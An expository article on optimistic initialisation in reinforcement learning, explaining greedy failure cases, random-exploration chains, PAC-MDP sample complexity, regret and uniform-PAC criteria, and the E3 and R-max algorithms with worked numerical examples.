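# Optimistic initialisation in reinforcement learning: what its guarantees of near-optimal exploration require

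## Learning to act in an unknown environment, and why greed and random trial fall short

Optimistic initialisation is a way to make an agent explore in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent starts with an estimate of each action's value that is at least as high as the true value, then always takes the action with the highest estimate. Untried actions keep their high estimates, which leads the agent to try them. The idea takes about one line of code, and it underlies some of the first proofs that an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible after a reasonable number of mistakes. Those proofs require much more than high initial estimates, and some of what they require is missing in the large environments and neural networks of current practice.

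### States, actions and values

The theory mostly models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with mean R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s,a,s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and stay the same over time. The agent can see which state it is in but does not know R or T. One action in one state makes a state-action pair (a "pair" from here on). There are SA pairs, and the agent has to gather its data pair by pair.

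A policy is a rule for choosing actions. We compare policies by their expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon. When γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward that far away has roughly a third of the weight of an immediate one.

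Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) available in s. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, set out, Q* satisfies a recursive equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s,a,s′) · max Q*(s′,a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If no single reward exceeds R_max, no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), which is the usual choice for the upper bound V_max. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100.

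In every state, a greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. This would be optimal if the estimates equalled the true values Q*, but the agent has only a table of estimates Q, which it must improve while using it to choose actions.

Q-learning, the best-known method for this, changes one entry after each step. Having taken a in s, received r and arrived in s′, the agent sets

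Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new sample. The sample includes the estimated value of the next state, so both information about distant rewards and errors in the estimates spread backwards through the table.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it never estimates R or T. A model-based agent estimates both from its counts of what followed each action, then computes values by planning in the estimated MDP. It needs more memory and computation, but it usually learns more from each step of experience. Kaelbling and colleagues compared the two approaches on a maze of 3,277 states. Q-learning took 531,000 steps to settle and made the same number of value updates. Dyna, which learns a model and replays it between real steps, took 62,000 steps but made about three million value updates.

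### How a greedy agent gets stuck

Acting greedily from the start can fail, even if the estimates improve with data. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives about the smallest example of this, with one state and two actions. Left always gives a reward of 0.1, right always gives a reward of 1, and both estimates start at zero.

The agent has to break the tie at random. Suppose it goes left. It receives 0.1, and the estimate for left rises above zero. Left now has the highest estimate in the only state, so the agent goes left forever. If it had gone right first, it would have gone right forever. With probability one half, it settles on an action worth a tenth of the alternative, and more experience doesn't help because all of it comes from going left.

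When rewards are never negative, starting every value estimate at zero is pessimistic, because zero is the lowest value an action could have. Any action that has earned a reward then looks better to the agent than every action it hasn't tried.

Trying each action once before turning greedy fixes this example, but only because the rewards have no noise. Suppose instead that one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.1, the better action gives 0 on its first trial. The agent then never tries it again, because its average of 0 is below the other action's 0.5, and earns 0.4 less per step on average than it would with the better action. The lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* state more generally that once the sample average of the best action falls below its true mean, a greedy agent has a positive probability of choosing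 a worse action from then on.

In both cases, the agent underestimates an action and so stops collecting the data that would correct the estimate. If it overestimates an action instead, it takes that action and sees from the results that the estimate was too high.

### Why random trial is slow

The common remedy is to add randomness. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Boltzmann exploration can choose any action but favours those with higher estimates. Either method would eventually lead the agent above to try the action it neglected. Under ε-greedy with ε at 10 per cent, this would take about 20 steps on average.

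Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often and lowers α at a suitable rate. An agent can meet the first condition by never ceasing to choose some actions at random. Kaelbling and colleagues call guarantees of eventual convergence reassuring but useless in practical terms, and a simple chain of states shows why.

The chain goes back to Whitehead (1991), who found in *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning* that the search time of unbiased Q-learning can grow exponentially with the depth of the state space. *Efficient Exploration* uses a version with states 0 to N, where one action moves the agent forward one state and the other returns it to state 0. The only reward is at the far end, and all estimates start at zero.

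If N is 20 and the agent chooses uniformly at random, it reaches the end only by picking "forward" 20 times in a row, which has probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million attempts. The expected wait is about 2.1 million steps, and at N = 40 it is about 2.2 trillion. The agent also learns nothing from failed attempts, because each step yields a reward of zero and a next state valued at zero, so the update leaves the whole table at zero.

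More refined random exploration doesn't help. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions uniformly when all estimates are equal. An ε-greedy agent can do far worse than uniform if its tie-breaking rule favours the reset. With ε at 10 per cent, it moves forward on only one step in 20, and 20 forward moves in a row take on the order of 10²⁶ attempts. Adding actions also makes the problem harder. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this kind of environment a keylock and states more generally that in some MDPs, an agent that explores at random with a fixed probability needs, at least half the time, on the order of A to the power S explorations to find a near-optimal policy.

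The chain is a worst case. Many tasks offer small rewards along the way, which would let a random explorer make progress. But a guarantee for all MDPs has to cover the chain too. Random trial fails there because the agent decides separately at each state whether to experiment, and nothing directs it towards the part of the environment it has not seen. Reaching that part takes a series of deliberate moves through familiar states.

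### Optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty makes the agent explore deliberately. The agent still acts greedily, but its value estimates are too high wherever it lacks data. Optimistic initialisation is the simplest version of this approach. Every Q-value starts at V_max or another level at or above its true value. A model-based agent instead starts with a model in which every action in every state has the maximum value.

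In the two-action example, suppose both estimates start at 2, with α = ½ and, to keep the arithmetic short, γ = 0. Going left once lowers the estimate for left to 1.05. The agent then switches to right, whose estimate falls through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 towards its true value of 1. When that estimate dips below 1.05, the agent tries left once more, which lowers the estimate for left to 0.575. From then on it always goes right, because the estimate for right never drops below 1, so it wastes two steps in total.

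An informal argument for why this should work in general again considers a single state, and assumes that every estimate is at least as high as the true value. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best action, which is at least the best action's true value. The agent's loss compared with the best action is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimated the action it took. If the overestimate is small, the choice was nearly optimal, and if it is large, the agent has a new observation with which to correct it.

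Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the same argument using ranges of plausible values. If the range for the chosen action is narrow, its payoff is close to the best available, and if the range is wide, the action is worth learning more about. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, extend the idea to many states. They argue that the optimal policy for an optimistic model either is optimal in the real environment or leads to efficient learning, and that the agent need not know in advance which will happen.

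When there are many states, optimism about an untried action must spread to the states that lead to it. The maximum in the update passes the untried action's high value back to the actions that lead there, so the agent heads towards what it has not seen. On the chain, suppose the agent remembers where each action led, plans with that knowledge, and assumes that any untried action leads straight to the goal. In the worst case, it tries the reset first at each new state, then returns through the states it knows and tries the other action. For 20 forward moves this takes 230 steps, against an expected 2.1 million for random choice. Kaelbling and colleagues give growth rates of n² for this assumption and 2ⁿ for random exploration in an environment of Whitehead's.

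Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, note that initial values set much too high take a long time to come down, and until they do the agent keeps visiting states of little value.

### A useful trick, mostly without proof

Researchers used optimism for about a decade before anyone gave a general justification for it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the principle to work by Kaelbling, Sutton, and Thrun and Möller in the early 1990s, and describes it as ad hoc at that stage.

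Kaelbling's interval estimation dealt with the single-state case. For each action, the agent counts trials and successes, computes a confidence interval for the success rate, and picks the action with the highest upper bound. An action that has succeeded 8 times in 16 has a 95 per cent interval with an upper bound of about 0.75. One that has succeeded 240 times in 400 has a better average, 0.6, but its upper bound is near 0.65, so the agent picks the action it has tried less. The method did very well in experiments. Early attempts to extend it to MDPs also looked good in experiments but, as Strehl and Littman point out, came with no formal results.

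Sutton's version, introduced with Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, adds a bonus proportional to √n to the reward of each state-action pair, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that pair. In one experiment, a shortcut opened in a maze after 3,000 steps, and of the three systems Sutton tested, only the one with the bonus found it. Before the shortcut appeared, that system had earned slightly less than it could have, because it kept retrying actions it had already tested. Sutton expected it to fall behind eventually in any environment that never changes. The later guarantees, by contrast, concern MDPs that do not change, and their bonuses shrink as visits accumulate.

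Optimistic initialisation was in textbooks by the late 1990s. Sutton and Barto's 1998 book covers it under the name "optimistic initial values" and, as quoted by Brafman and Tennenholtz, calls it "a simple trick that can be quite effective on stationary problems". Kaelbling and colleagues had listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques", though they used it for every method in their maze comparison. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that none of this earlier work gave the optimistic bias a theoretical justification, and offered their own algorithm, R-max, as the formal justification. Their claim about the earlier work is a little too sweeping. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* had already shown that a simple change in initialisation or task representation makes reaching a goal tractable for Q-learning, where previous work had found exponential search times. But that result covers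 deterministic environments, where a single trial reveals everything about a state-action pair.

Noise can undermine the informal argument, which assumes that every estimate is at least as high as the true value. High starting values guarantee this only at the start. A few unlucky samples can push the estimate for the best action below its true value, leaving the agent in the same position as the greedy one. Kaelbling and colleagues admit this danger and add that the risk can be made arbitrarily small, but they don't say what that requires in an MDP. The claim that "the agent learns something" is also of little use without knowing how many observations each state-action pair needs and how many pairs there are. On the chain, an agent can recover from a bad experiment by walking back from state 0, but in other environments it may have no way back.

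The claim that an agent "either does well or learns" becomes a theorem only under certain conditions on its estimates, the amount there is to learn and the environment. Those conditions depend on what the theorem should promise. The promise has to allow for some mistakes, because an agent that starts in ignorance is bound to make them, and nobody can say in advance when.

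## What "near-optimal" and "efficient" mean in the theorems

The strictest standard for a learning agent is to earn as much reward as any agent could with the same initial knowledge. This standard is precise only if the agent starts with a probability for every MDP it might be in. Strehl, Li and Littman point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009) that even then, computing the best behaviour is extremely difficult outside a few special cases. A weaker standard, near-optimal discounted reward from the first step onwards, is unattainable because the early steps count the most. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight, and an agent that does not yet know the MDP will waste many of them.

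The theorems therefore require less, and their requirements differ. Fiechter (1994) gave the first polynomial guarantee, for an agent that can return to a fixed start state through a reset action and must find a policy that is near-optimal from that state. Strehl and Littman explain that a reset is appealing because, without one, an arbitrary first choice could trap the agent in a poor part of the environment. But most environments have no reset, and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) does not require one. Its algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), has separate guarantees for average reward and discounted reward.

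### Average reward and mixing time

Without discounting, the natural score is the average reward per step. Early mistakes affect this average less as the run gets longer, so a thousand bad steps hardly matter in a run of ten million. It is less clear what to compare the agent with after a finite number of steps, because which policy is better can depend on when the run ends. A policy that earns nothing on its way to a remote state with a high reward may outscore one that earns a modest reward at once, but only if the run is long enough.

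Kearns and Singh illustrate the problem with two states and a single action. State 0 gives no reward, and at each step the agent has a small probability Δ of moving to state 1, where it stays forever and receives a reward of R per step. The long-run average reward is therefore R. But if Δ = 0.001 and R = 1, the agent spends 1,000 steps in state 0 on average, and its expected average reward takes about 10,000 steps to come within 0.1 of the long-run average. No learning algorithm could speed this up, because the agent has only one action available.

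The ε-return mixing time of a policy is the smallest T such that, from every starting state, the policy's expected average reward over any T or more steps is within ε of its long-run average. In the example it is about 10,000 for ε = 0.1. The usual mixing time of a Markov chain is the time the distribution over states takes to settle. The return mixing time can be much shorter, because a policy may move for a long time among states that all give the same reward.

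E3's undiscounted guarantee compares the agent only with policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward the agent actually receives, including during its early mistakes, comes within ε of the best long-run average among those policies. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in T, S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and the maximal reward. The agent needn't know T, since it can run the algorithm for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, competing with policies that mix more and more slowly.

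### Halting with a good policy

Discounting removes the need for a mixing time, because every policy earns nearly all its discounted value within a fixed number of steps. After (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(R_max/(ε(1 − γ))) steps, later rewards add at most ε in total. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 690 steps.

With discounted rewards, however, the effect of early mistakes does not shrink over time. Kearns and Singh therefore ask only that the agent halt, after polynomially many steps, in some state s with a policy whose value from s is at least V*(s) − ε. Discounting restarts when the agent halts, so rewards earned earlier don't count. The agent may know nothing useful about other states.

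One could score a whole run by averaging the discounted return over all the states the agent visits. Strehl and Littman note that maximising this average is equivalent to maximising average reward, so the discount factor plays no role.

### Counting the bad steps

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, found the difference between E3's two guarantees somewhat artificial and saw no connection between mixing times and how E3 behaves. He proposed a single measure for an agent that never halts, the number of steps at which it is not acting near-optimally.

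To make this exact, Kakade treats the learning algorithm itself as a policy, one that chooses actions from the whole history and not just from the current state. Write A_t for the algorithm as it stands at step t, with everything it has seen so far. Its value from the current state s_t is the expected discounted reward if it simply goes on running, with all the exploring and learning that involves. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t at which

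V^{A_t}(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε

An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and colleagues call it *efficient* PAC-MDP if its memory and its computation per step are also polynomial. *EUBRL* (2025), which studies a Bayesian method that uses uncertainty to guide exploration, still proves its result for discounted MDPs under this definition.

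The count doesn't quite match the everyday meaning of exploration. A step can count as bad even when the agent takes the best action, if the agent is about to take a detour that loses too much reward. A detour that loses less than ε may not count at all.

The polynomial limits the number of mistakes over the agent's whole life, however long it runs, but sets no deadline for them. Suppose a door opens once in a million steps on average, and behind it are rooms the agent has never seen. The agent will make mistakes in those rooms, however well it behaved before the door opened. Strehl and Littman conclude that one can hope to limit only the number of mistakes, not their timing. They also don't require the agent to know when its policy has become good. This differs from the original PAC model, which Valiant devised for learning from labelled examples, where the learner makes its mistakes first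 and then commits to an answer.

The definition also counts every bad step equally, however bad it is. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a step adds one to the count whether the policy falls 1.01 or 100 short of the optimum. In a fraction δ of runs, the theorems limit neither the number of bad steps nor how bad they are.

The count excludes reward the agent has already lost, because each comparison starts from the agent's current state. If a mistake takes the agent from a state with V* = 100 to a region where V* is 10 and from which it cannot return, an agent that then earns 10 is optimal by this measure. Strehl and Littman's "average loss" is closer to a measure of the reward the agent actually receives. For each step t, it subtracts the discounted rewards received from t onwards from V*(s_t), then averages the differences over the run. They prove that an algorithm with polynomial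 sample complexity also achieves a small average loss in polynomial time. But this measure also starts from the states the agent has reached, so a permanent fall in V* does not add to the loss at steps after the fall.

### Regret, and one run scored twice

Most of the theory now concerns episodic tasks, in which the agent starts again after every H steps. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret over K episodes as the sum of the shortfalls V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁), where s₁ is the episode's starting state and π is the policy the agent follows in that episode. "Sublinear" regret grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

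A small example has one state and three actions, called best, fair and poor, with average rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.2. Each episode lasts one step, so a policy's shortfall is that of its action. In this example, ε = 0.1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | poor | fair | best | fair | fair | poor | fair | best | fair | fair |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
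| Bad steps so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Regret so far | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.9 |

The run has a sample complexity of 2 and a regret of 1.9. If the poor action were worth 0.85, the sample complexity would still be 2, but the regret would drop to 0.6. If the agent took the fair action forever after these ten steps, the sample complexity would stay at 2, while the regret would grow by 50 every thousand steps. Lowering ε to 0.01 would raise the sample complexity of the original ten steps to 8. Moving the two poor actions to steps 9 and 10 would change neither final score.

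A separate goal is to identify one good policy after a training phase. In *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner needs a rule for gathering data, a rule for when to stop, and a final policy that is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The reward it earns during training doesn't matter. This goal suits a simulator or a laboratory, where failures do little harm.

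Low regret is enough to reach this goal. Chen and colleagues randomly pick one of the K policies the agent has used. The expected shortfall of that policy is the expected regret divided by K. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity is at least 1/δ times its mean is at most δ. If expected regret is 10√K, the expected shortfall after a million episodes is 0.01, and with probability at least 90 per cent the chosen policy is within 0.1 of optimal. In the ten-step run, the expected shortfall of a randomly picked policy is 0.19, with a one-in-five chance of picking the poor action.

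### Which guarantees imply which

Neither a limit on the number of bad steps nor a limit on regret implies the other. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, worked out how the two are related for episodic MDPs. They count bad episodes, whereas Kakade counts bad steps.

A PAC guarantee for one fixed ε allows an agent to be ε/2 worse than optimal in every episode, in which case its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Many PAC algorithms behave like this by design, because they stop learning once their policy is good enough. A designer who knows the number of episodes T in advance can choose ε to suit it. If the guarantee's bound on the number of episodes in which the agent is more than ε worse than optimal grows as 1/ε², the best regret bound that follows is of order T^(2/3). Good regret algorithms achieve regret of order √T. For a million episodes,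 ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

Low regret also does not limit the number of bad episodes. An agent that plays perfectly except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it loses 1 each time, has a regret of at most √T after T episodes but makes infinitely many mistakes. Dann and colleagues give the example of a medical system that has an optimal regret bound but could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

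The conflict is sharper for *expected* regret, because no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound at small ε. Suppose action 1 has an average reward of 0.55 and action 2 has an average reward of 0.5. An agent with a PAC bound for some ε below 0.05 must, with high probability, give up action 2 after finitely many tries. Now suppose action 2's average reward is actually 0.6. There is some small probability that its early results look just as poor, in which case the agent gives it up and loses 0.05 per step forever. The agent's expected regret therefore grows linearly with T, even though the probability of this mistake is small. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep trying action 2 forever in the first case, which would break the PAC bound.

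High-probability regret avoids this conflict because its bound may fail with probability δ. Dann and colleagues connect it to PAC through a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC. Let N_ε be the number of episodes whose policy is more than ε worse than optimal. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for every ε > 0 *at once*. An agent that keeps using a policy ε/2 worse than optimal is not uniform-PAC, because N_{ε/4} is then infinite.

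Uniform-PAC implies an ordinary PAC bound at every ε, and also that the agent's policies converge to optimal ones with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound grows as 1/ε², as is usual, it also implies high-probability regret of order √T. Suppose N_ε, the number of episodes with shortfall above ε, is at most C/ε² for all ε. Then the k-th largest shortfall can't exceed √(C/k), because otherwise k episodes would have shortfalls above some ε > √(C/k), which would violate the bound. Summing over T episodes gives regret of at most 2√(CT).

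To meet the criterion, an agent must keep learning forever but stop retrying actions it has good reason to think are poor. Dann and colleagues found that existing PAC algorithms failed to keep learning and existing regret algorithms failed to stop retrying such actions. Their optimistic algorithm, UBEV, meets both requirements. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PAC and regret as complementary views of the same statistical problem. That description fits uniform-PAC algorithms but not an agent with a guarantee at a single ε. The results also cover only episodic tasks. Dann and colleagues left tasks without episodes to future work, and Chen and colleagues still list online learning in discounted MDPs as not fully solved.

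Uniform-PAC also doesn't restrict when bad steps occur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it permits a terrible policy at some very late step. They propose a limit on the shortfall at each step t that shrinks as t grows, at best at a rate of about 1/√t, and prove that a guarantee at this rate implies near-optimal uniform-PAC. In single-state problems, algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data suggest it is suboptimal can achieve the best rate, but optimistic algorithms can't. This is a real disadvantage of optimism for someone who cares about late failures, and reducing the number of bad steps would not remove it.

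### What "polynomial" rules out

A polynomial bound rules out, for every MDP, the exponential waiting times that random exploration has on the chain, but it can still allow waiting times longer than any agent could run.

Strehl and colleagues bound the number of bad steps R-max takes by S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a modest problem with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is one per cent of V_max, the bound is 4 × 10¹⁶ bad steps. An agent taking a thousand steps per second would need about 1.3 million years to take that many.

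On a short chain, the polynomial is even larger than the average number of steps random choice takes. With 40 forward moves and the same γ and ε, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁵, more than a thousand times the 2.2 × 10¹² steps that random choice takes on average. With 100 forward moves, the formula gives 2 × 10¹⁶, while random choice takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps.

These bounds are upper limits, and an agent can do far better in practice. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to minimise theirs, and conceded that they were "far too large" to support a claim of practical relevance. The formula is more informative about how the bound grows. Doubling the number of states multiplies the R-max bound by 4, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by 64. Much of the size of these bounds comes from the number of times the agent must try each action before it relies on its estimates. In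 Kearns and Singh's analysis of E3, that number grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

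## Counting visits: how E3 and R-max separate known from unknown

E3 and R-max both learn by counting where each action leads. Once the agent has tried an action often enough, it treats the recorded frequencies as the true transition probabilities. Until then, neither algorithm uses them in planning. E3 makes two plans, one in which the unknown parts of the environment have no value and one in which only reaching them has value. R-max makes a single plan in which anything unknown gives the maximum reward.

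### Wandering until a state is known

In a state it has never visited, an agent running E3 takes an arbitrary action. In a state it has visited but does not yet know, it takes the action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. Once the agent has tried every action in a state m times, the state counts as known, and the agent no longer uses balanced wandering there.

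With S states and A actions, a state becomes known after Am visits. While no state is known, each has had at most Am − 1 visits, so the agent can wander for at most S(Am − 1) steps before some state becomes known. With 10 states, 2 actions and m = 100, that is 1,990 steps. However long the agent runs, it wanders for at most SAm steps in total, or 2,000 in this example.

The agent then builds a partial model, the known-state MDP, which contains the known states, their rewards and the transitions among them, plus one extra state that represents all the other states. Any transition that would leave the known set leads to the extra state instead. The agent can't leave the extra state and receives no reward there.

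E3 assumes that rewards are never negative, so a policy earns at least as much in the real MDP as in the known-state MDP, whatever the unknown states contain. (If some rewards are negative, adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them non-negative.) However, the agent has only an estimate of the known-state MDP, which uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities.

### Why a close model is good enough

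The agent follows whichever policy looks best in its model, so the model has to be accurate for every policy, including ones the agent has never tried. The simulation lemma shows that if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, every policy's return in the model is close to its true return.

Suppose each estimated transition probability is within η of the true one, and consider a policy's average reward over T steps. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove the lemma by replacing real probabilities with estimated ones, one step at a time. They start with a run in the real MDP and replace only the first step's probabilities. The probability of each of the S possible next states changes by at most η, so the path probabilities change by at most Sη in total. They then replace the probabilities of the second step, the third, and so on. After T replacements, the whole run takes place in the model,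 and the path probabilities have changed by at most STη in total. No path has an average reward above R_max, so the policy's average reward has changed by at most STηR_max.

If the error in each probability is at most ε/(STR_max), every policy's estimated return is therefore within ε of its true value. With S = 10, T = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.001.

Kearns and Singh's original proof needs much more accuracy. An error of η barely changes a transition probability of one half, but it can double a probability of η or reduce it to zero. Kearns and Singh therefore set aside all transitions with probability below some cutoff β. A policy takes one of these within T steps with probability at most βST. For the other transitions, the relative error is at most η/β per step, and it compounds over the T steps. Raising β increases the bound on the chance of taking a transition they set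 aside, while lowering it increases the bound on the relative error. They choose β = √η, so √η must be of order ε/(STG), where G is the largest possible T-step return. (G is at most R_max for average reward and T·R_max for discounted reward.) The permitted error η is the square of this, about 10⁻⁶ in the example, ignoring constants.

The error in an observed frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so an accuracy of η takes on the order of 1/η² tries. Since η is of order (ε/(STG))², E3's threshold m is of order (STG/ε)⁴, multiplied by the variance of the rewards and log(1/δ). In the example, (STG/ε)⁴ is 10¹².

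### Two plans, at least one of them useful

When the agent reaches a known state, it stops wandering and computes two plans for the next T steps, each by value iteration working backwards from the last step.

The exploitation plan maximises reward in the estimated known-state MDP. The exploration plan uses the same transitions, but the extra state gives a reward of R_max and the known states give none. The best policy is then the one that leaves the known set soonest and most surely. Kearns and Singh describe it as the policy most likely to leave within T steps. Strictly, that is true only if the extra state gives its reward once, at the end of the T steps, because a reward at every step also favours early arrival. This is easy to fix and doesn't affect the argument.

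By the explore-or-exploit lemma, for any known starting state and any α between 0 and 1, either some policy has a T-step return in the known-state MDP within α of the optimal return in the real MDP, or some policy leaves the known set within T steps with probability at least α/G.

The proof takes the policy that is optimal over T steps in the real MDP and splits its possible paths into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. The paths that stay have the same probabilities and rewards in the known-state MDP, so they contribute at most the policy's return there. If that return is more than α below the optimum, the paths that leave contribute at least α. No path can return more than G, so the policy leaves with probability at least α/G.

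Suppose the optimal policy averages 0.5 per step over the next T steps, rewards are at most 1, and no policy averages more than 0.3 in the known-state MDP. The other 0.2 must come from paths that leave the known set. Each of those paths averages at most 1 per step, so the optimal policy must take one of them with probability at least 0.2. The exploration plan only has to get the agent out of the known set, so the agent can compute it without knowing what the optimal policy does outside.

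In the simplest version of E3, the agent receives the optimal return as input. It follows the exploitation plan if that plan's return is within ε/2 of the optimal return. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan, which has a probability of at least ε/(2G) of reaching an unknown state, where the agent goes back to wandering.

Kearns and Singh then remove the need to know the optimal return by reversing the order. The agent first computes the probability that its exploration plan will succeed, and explores if this is at least ε/(2G). Otherwise, the lemma ensures that the exploitation plan is nearly optimal, so the agent can follow that plan instead.

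The drawback is that the agent explores every state it can reach with reasonable probability before it exploits anything. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest exploring with a probability that falls over time, such as 1/t at step t, and exploiting otherwise. This resembles ε-greedy exploration, except that the agent follows a plan to reach an unknown state instead of taking a random action.

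### Counting the escapes

Each attempt to explore succeeds with probability at least ε/(2G), and each success produces at least one step of wandering. The agent can take at most SAm steps of wandering before every state is known. On average, it therefore makes at most SAm · 2G/ε attempts, each lasting at most T steps. With an extra logarithmic factor, the bound holds with high probability. Every quantity in the product is polynomial, so the number of exploratory steps is polynomial too.

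In the worst case, the agent has to learn every state; there are then no unknown states to escape to and, by the lemma, only exploitation remains. However, the agent may find a near-optimal exploitation plan while much of the environment is still unknown, and under the discounted criterion it then halts with that plan.

When the goal is average reward, the agent has to make up for the reward it lost while exploring. If it earns nothing during exploratory stretches of T steps, it needs on the order of G/ε times as many stretches of exploitation to bring the average back within ε of the target. With G = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means about ten stretches of exploitation for each exploratory one.

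Three things can still go wrong, and Kearns and Singh allow each a probability of δ/3. The frequencies in some known state may be misleading despite the m tries, too many attempts to explore may fail, or the rewards may fall short of their expected values while the agent exploits.

### R-max: one plan for both jobs

R-max needs only one plan at a time, because its fictitious state gives a reward of R_max at every step. In the agent's initial model, every action in every state gives R_max and leads to this fictitious state. When the agent first tries an action in a state, it records the reward, which is assumed to be fixed in the 2002 version. It keeps the transition to the fictitious state until it has tried the action there m times, then replaces it with the observed transition frequencies and computes a new plan.

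R-max marks individual state-action pairs as known, whereas E3 marks whole states. R-max also does not need balanced wandering. As Strehl and colleagues note, the agent could just as well try one action m times before moving on to the next.

Suppose that T = 10, R_max = 1, and the agent knows how to earn 0.6 per step where it is. An unknown pair lies three unrewarded steps away. In the model, going there earns nothing for three steps and 1 for each of the other seven, an average of 0.7, so the agent goes. If the pair were five steps away, the trip would average only 0.5 even if the pair were as good as possible, so the agent would stay, which is the right choice over ten steps. An E3 agent that doesn't know the optimal return would still make the trip, because it explores whenever it is likely enough to reach an unknown pair.

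The implicit explore-or-exploit lemma shows that this works, and its proof is shorter than the one for E3. Assume for the moment that the model is exactly right about known pairs, and let p be the probability that the agent, following its plan, tries an unknown pair within T steps.

The plan's return in the model is at least the optimal return in the real MDP. The model is correct about known pairs and pays the maximum from the first unknown pair onwards, so the truly optimal policy would earn at least as much in the model as in reality, and the agent's plan is the best one for the model. Its real return can fall below its return in the model only on paths that include an unknown pair. The loss on each of these is at most R_max, so the average loss is at most p·R_max. Together these give

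actual return ≥ optimal return − p·R_max

If p is below α/R_max, the agent is within α of optimal. Otherwise, it tries an unknown pair with probability at least α/R_max, and each try brings that pair closer to the threshold. The agent never has to decide whether to explore or exploit. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of small errors in the known pairs, and the same pigeonhole count as before limits the agent to SAm tries of unknown pairs.

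Kakade proves the inequality in this form for rewards of at most 1 and shows that it holds from any step in the T-step plan, which matters for his count of bad steps. An agent that follows a single plan has a value close to that plan's. E3 instead switches between an exploitation plan and an exploration plan, so its value is not that of either plan, and Kakade conjectured that a direct variant of E3 would have a larger bound.

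### When someone is working against the agent

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for a harder setting than an MDP, the zero-sum stochastic game. In each state, the agent and an adversary choose actions at the same time. Their actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and whatever one side gains the other loses. The agent aims for the return it can guarantee against any adversary. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action.

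E3's explicit choice is difficult here because the agent has to calculate its probability of reaching an unknown state to decide whether to explore, and that probability now depends on the adversary. If the agent commits to exploring, the adversary may be able to keep it among known states where it earns little and learns nothing. Brafman and Tennenholtz considered a straightforward extension of E3 unlikely to be feasible, but they didn't prove that no version could handle this.

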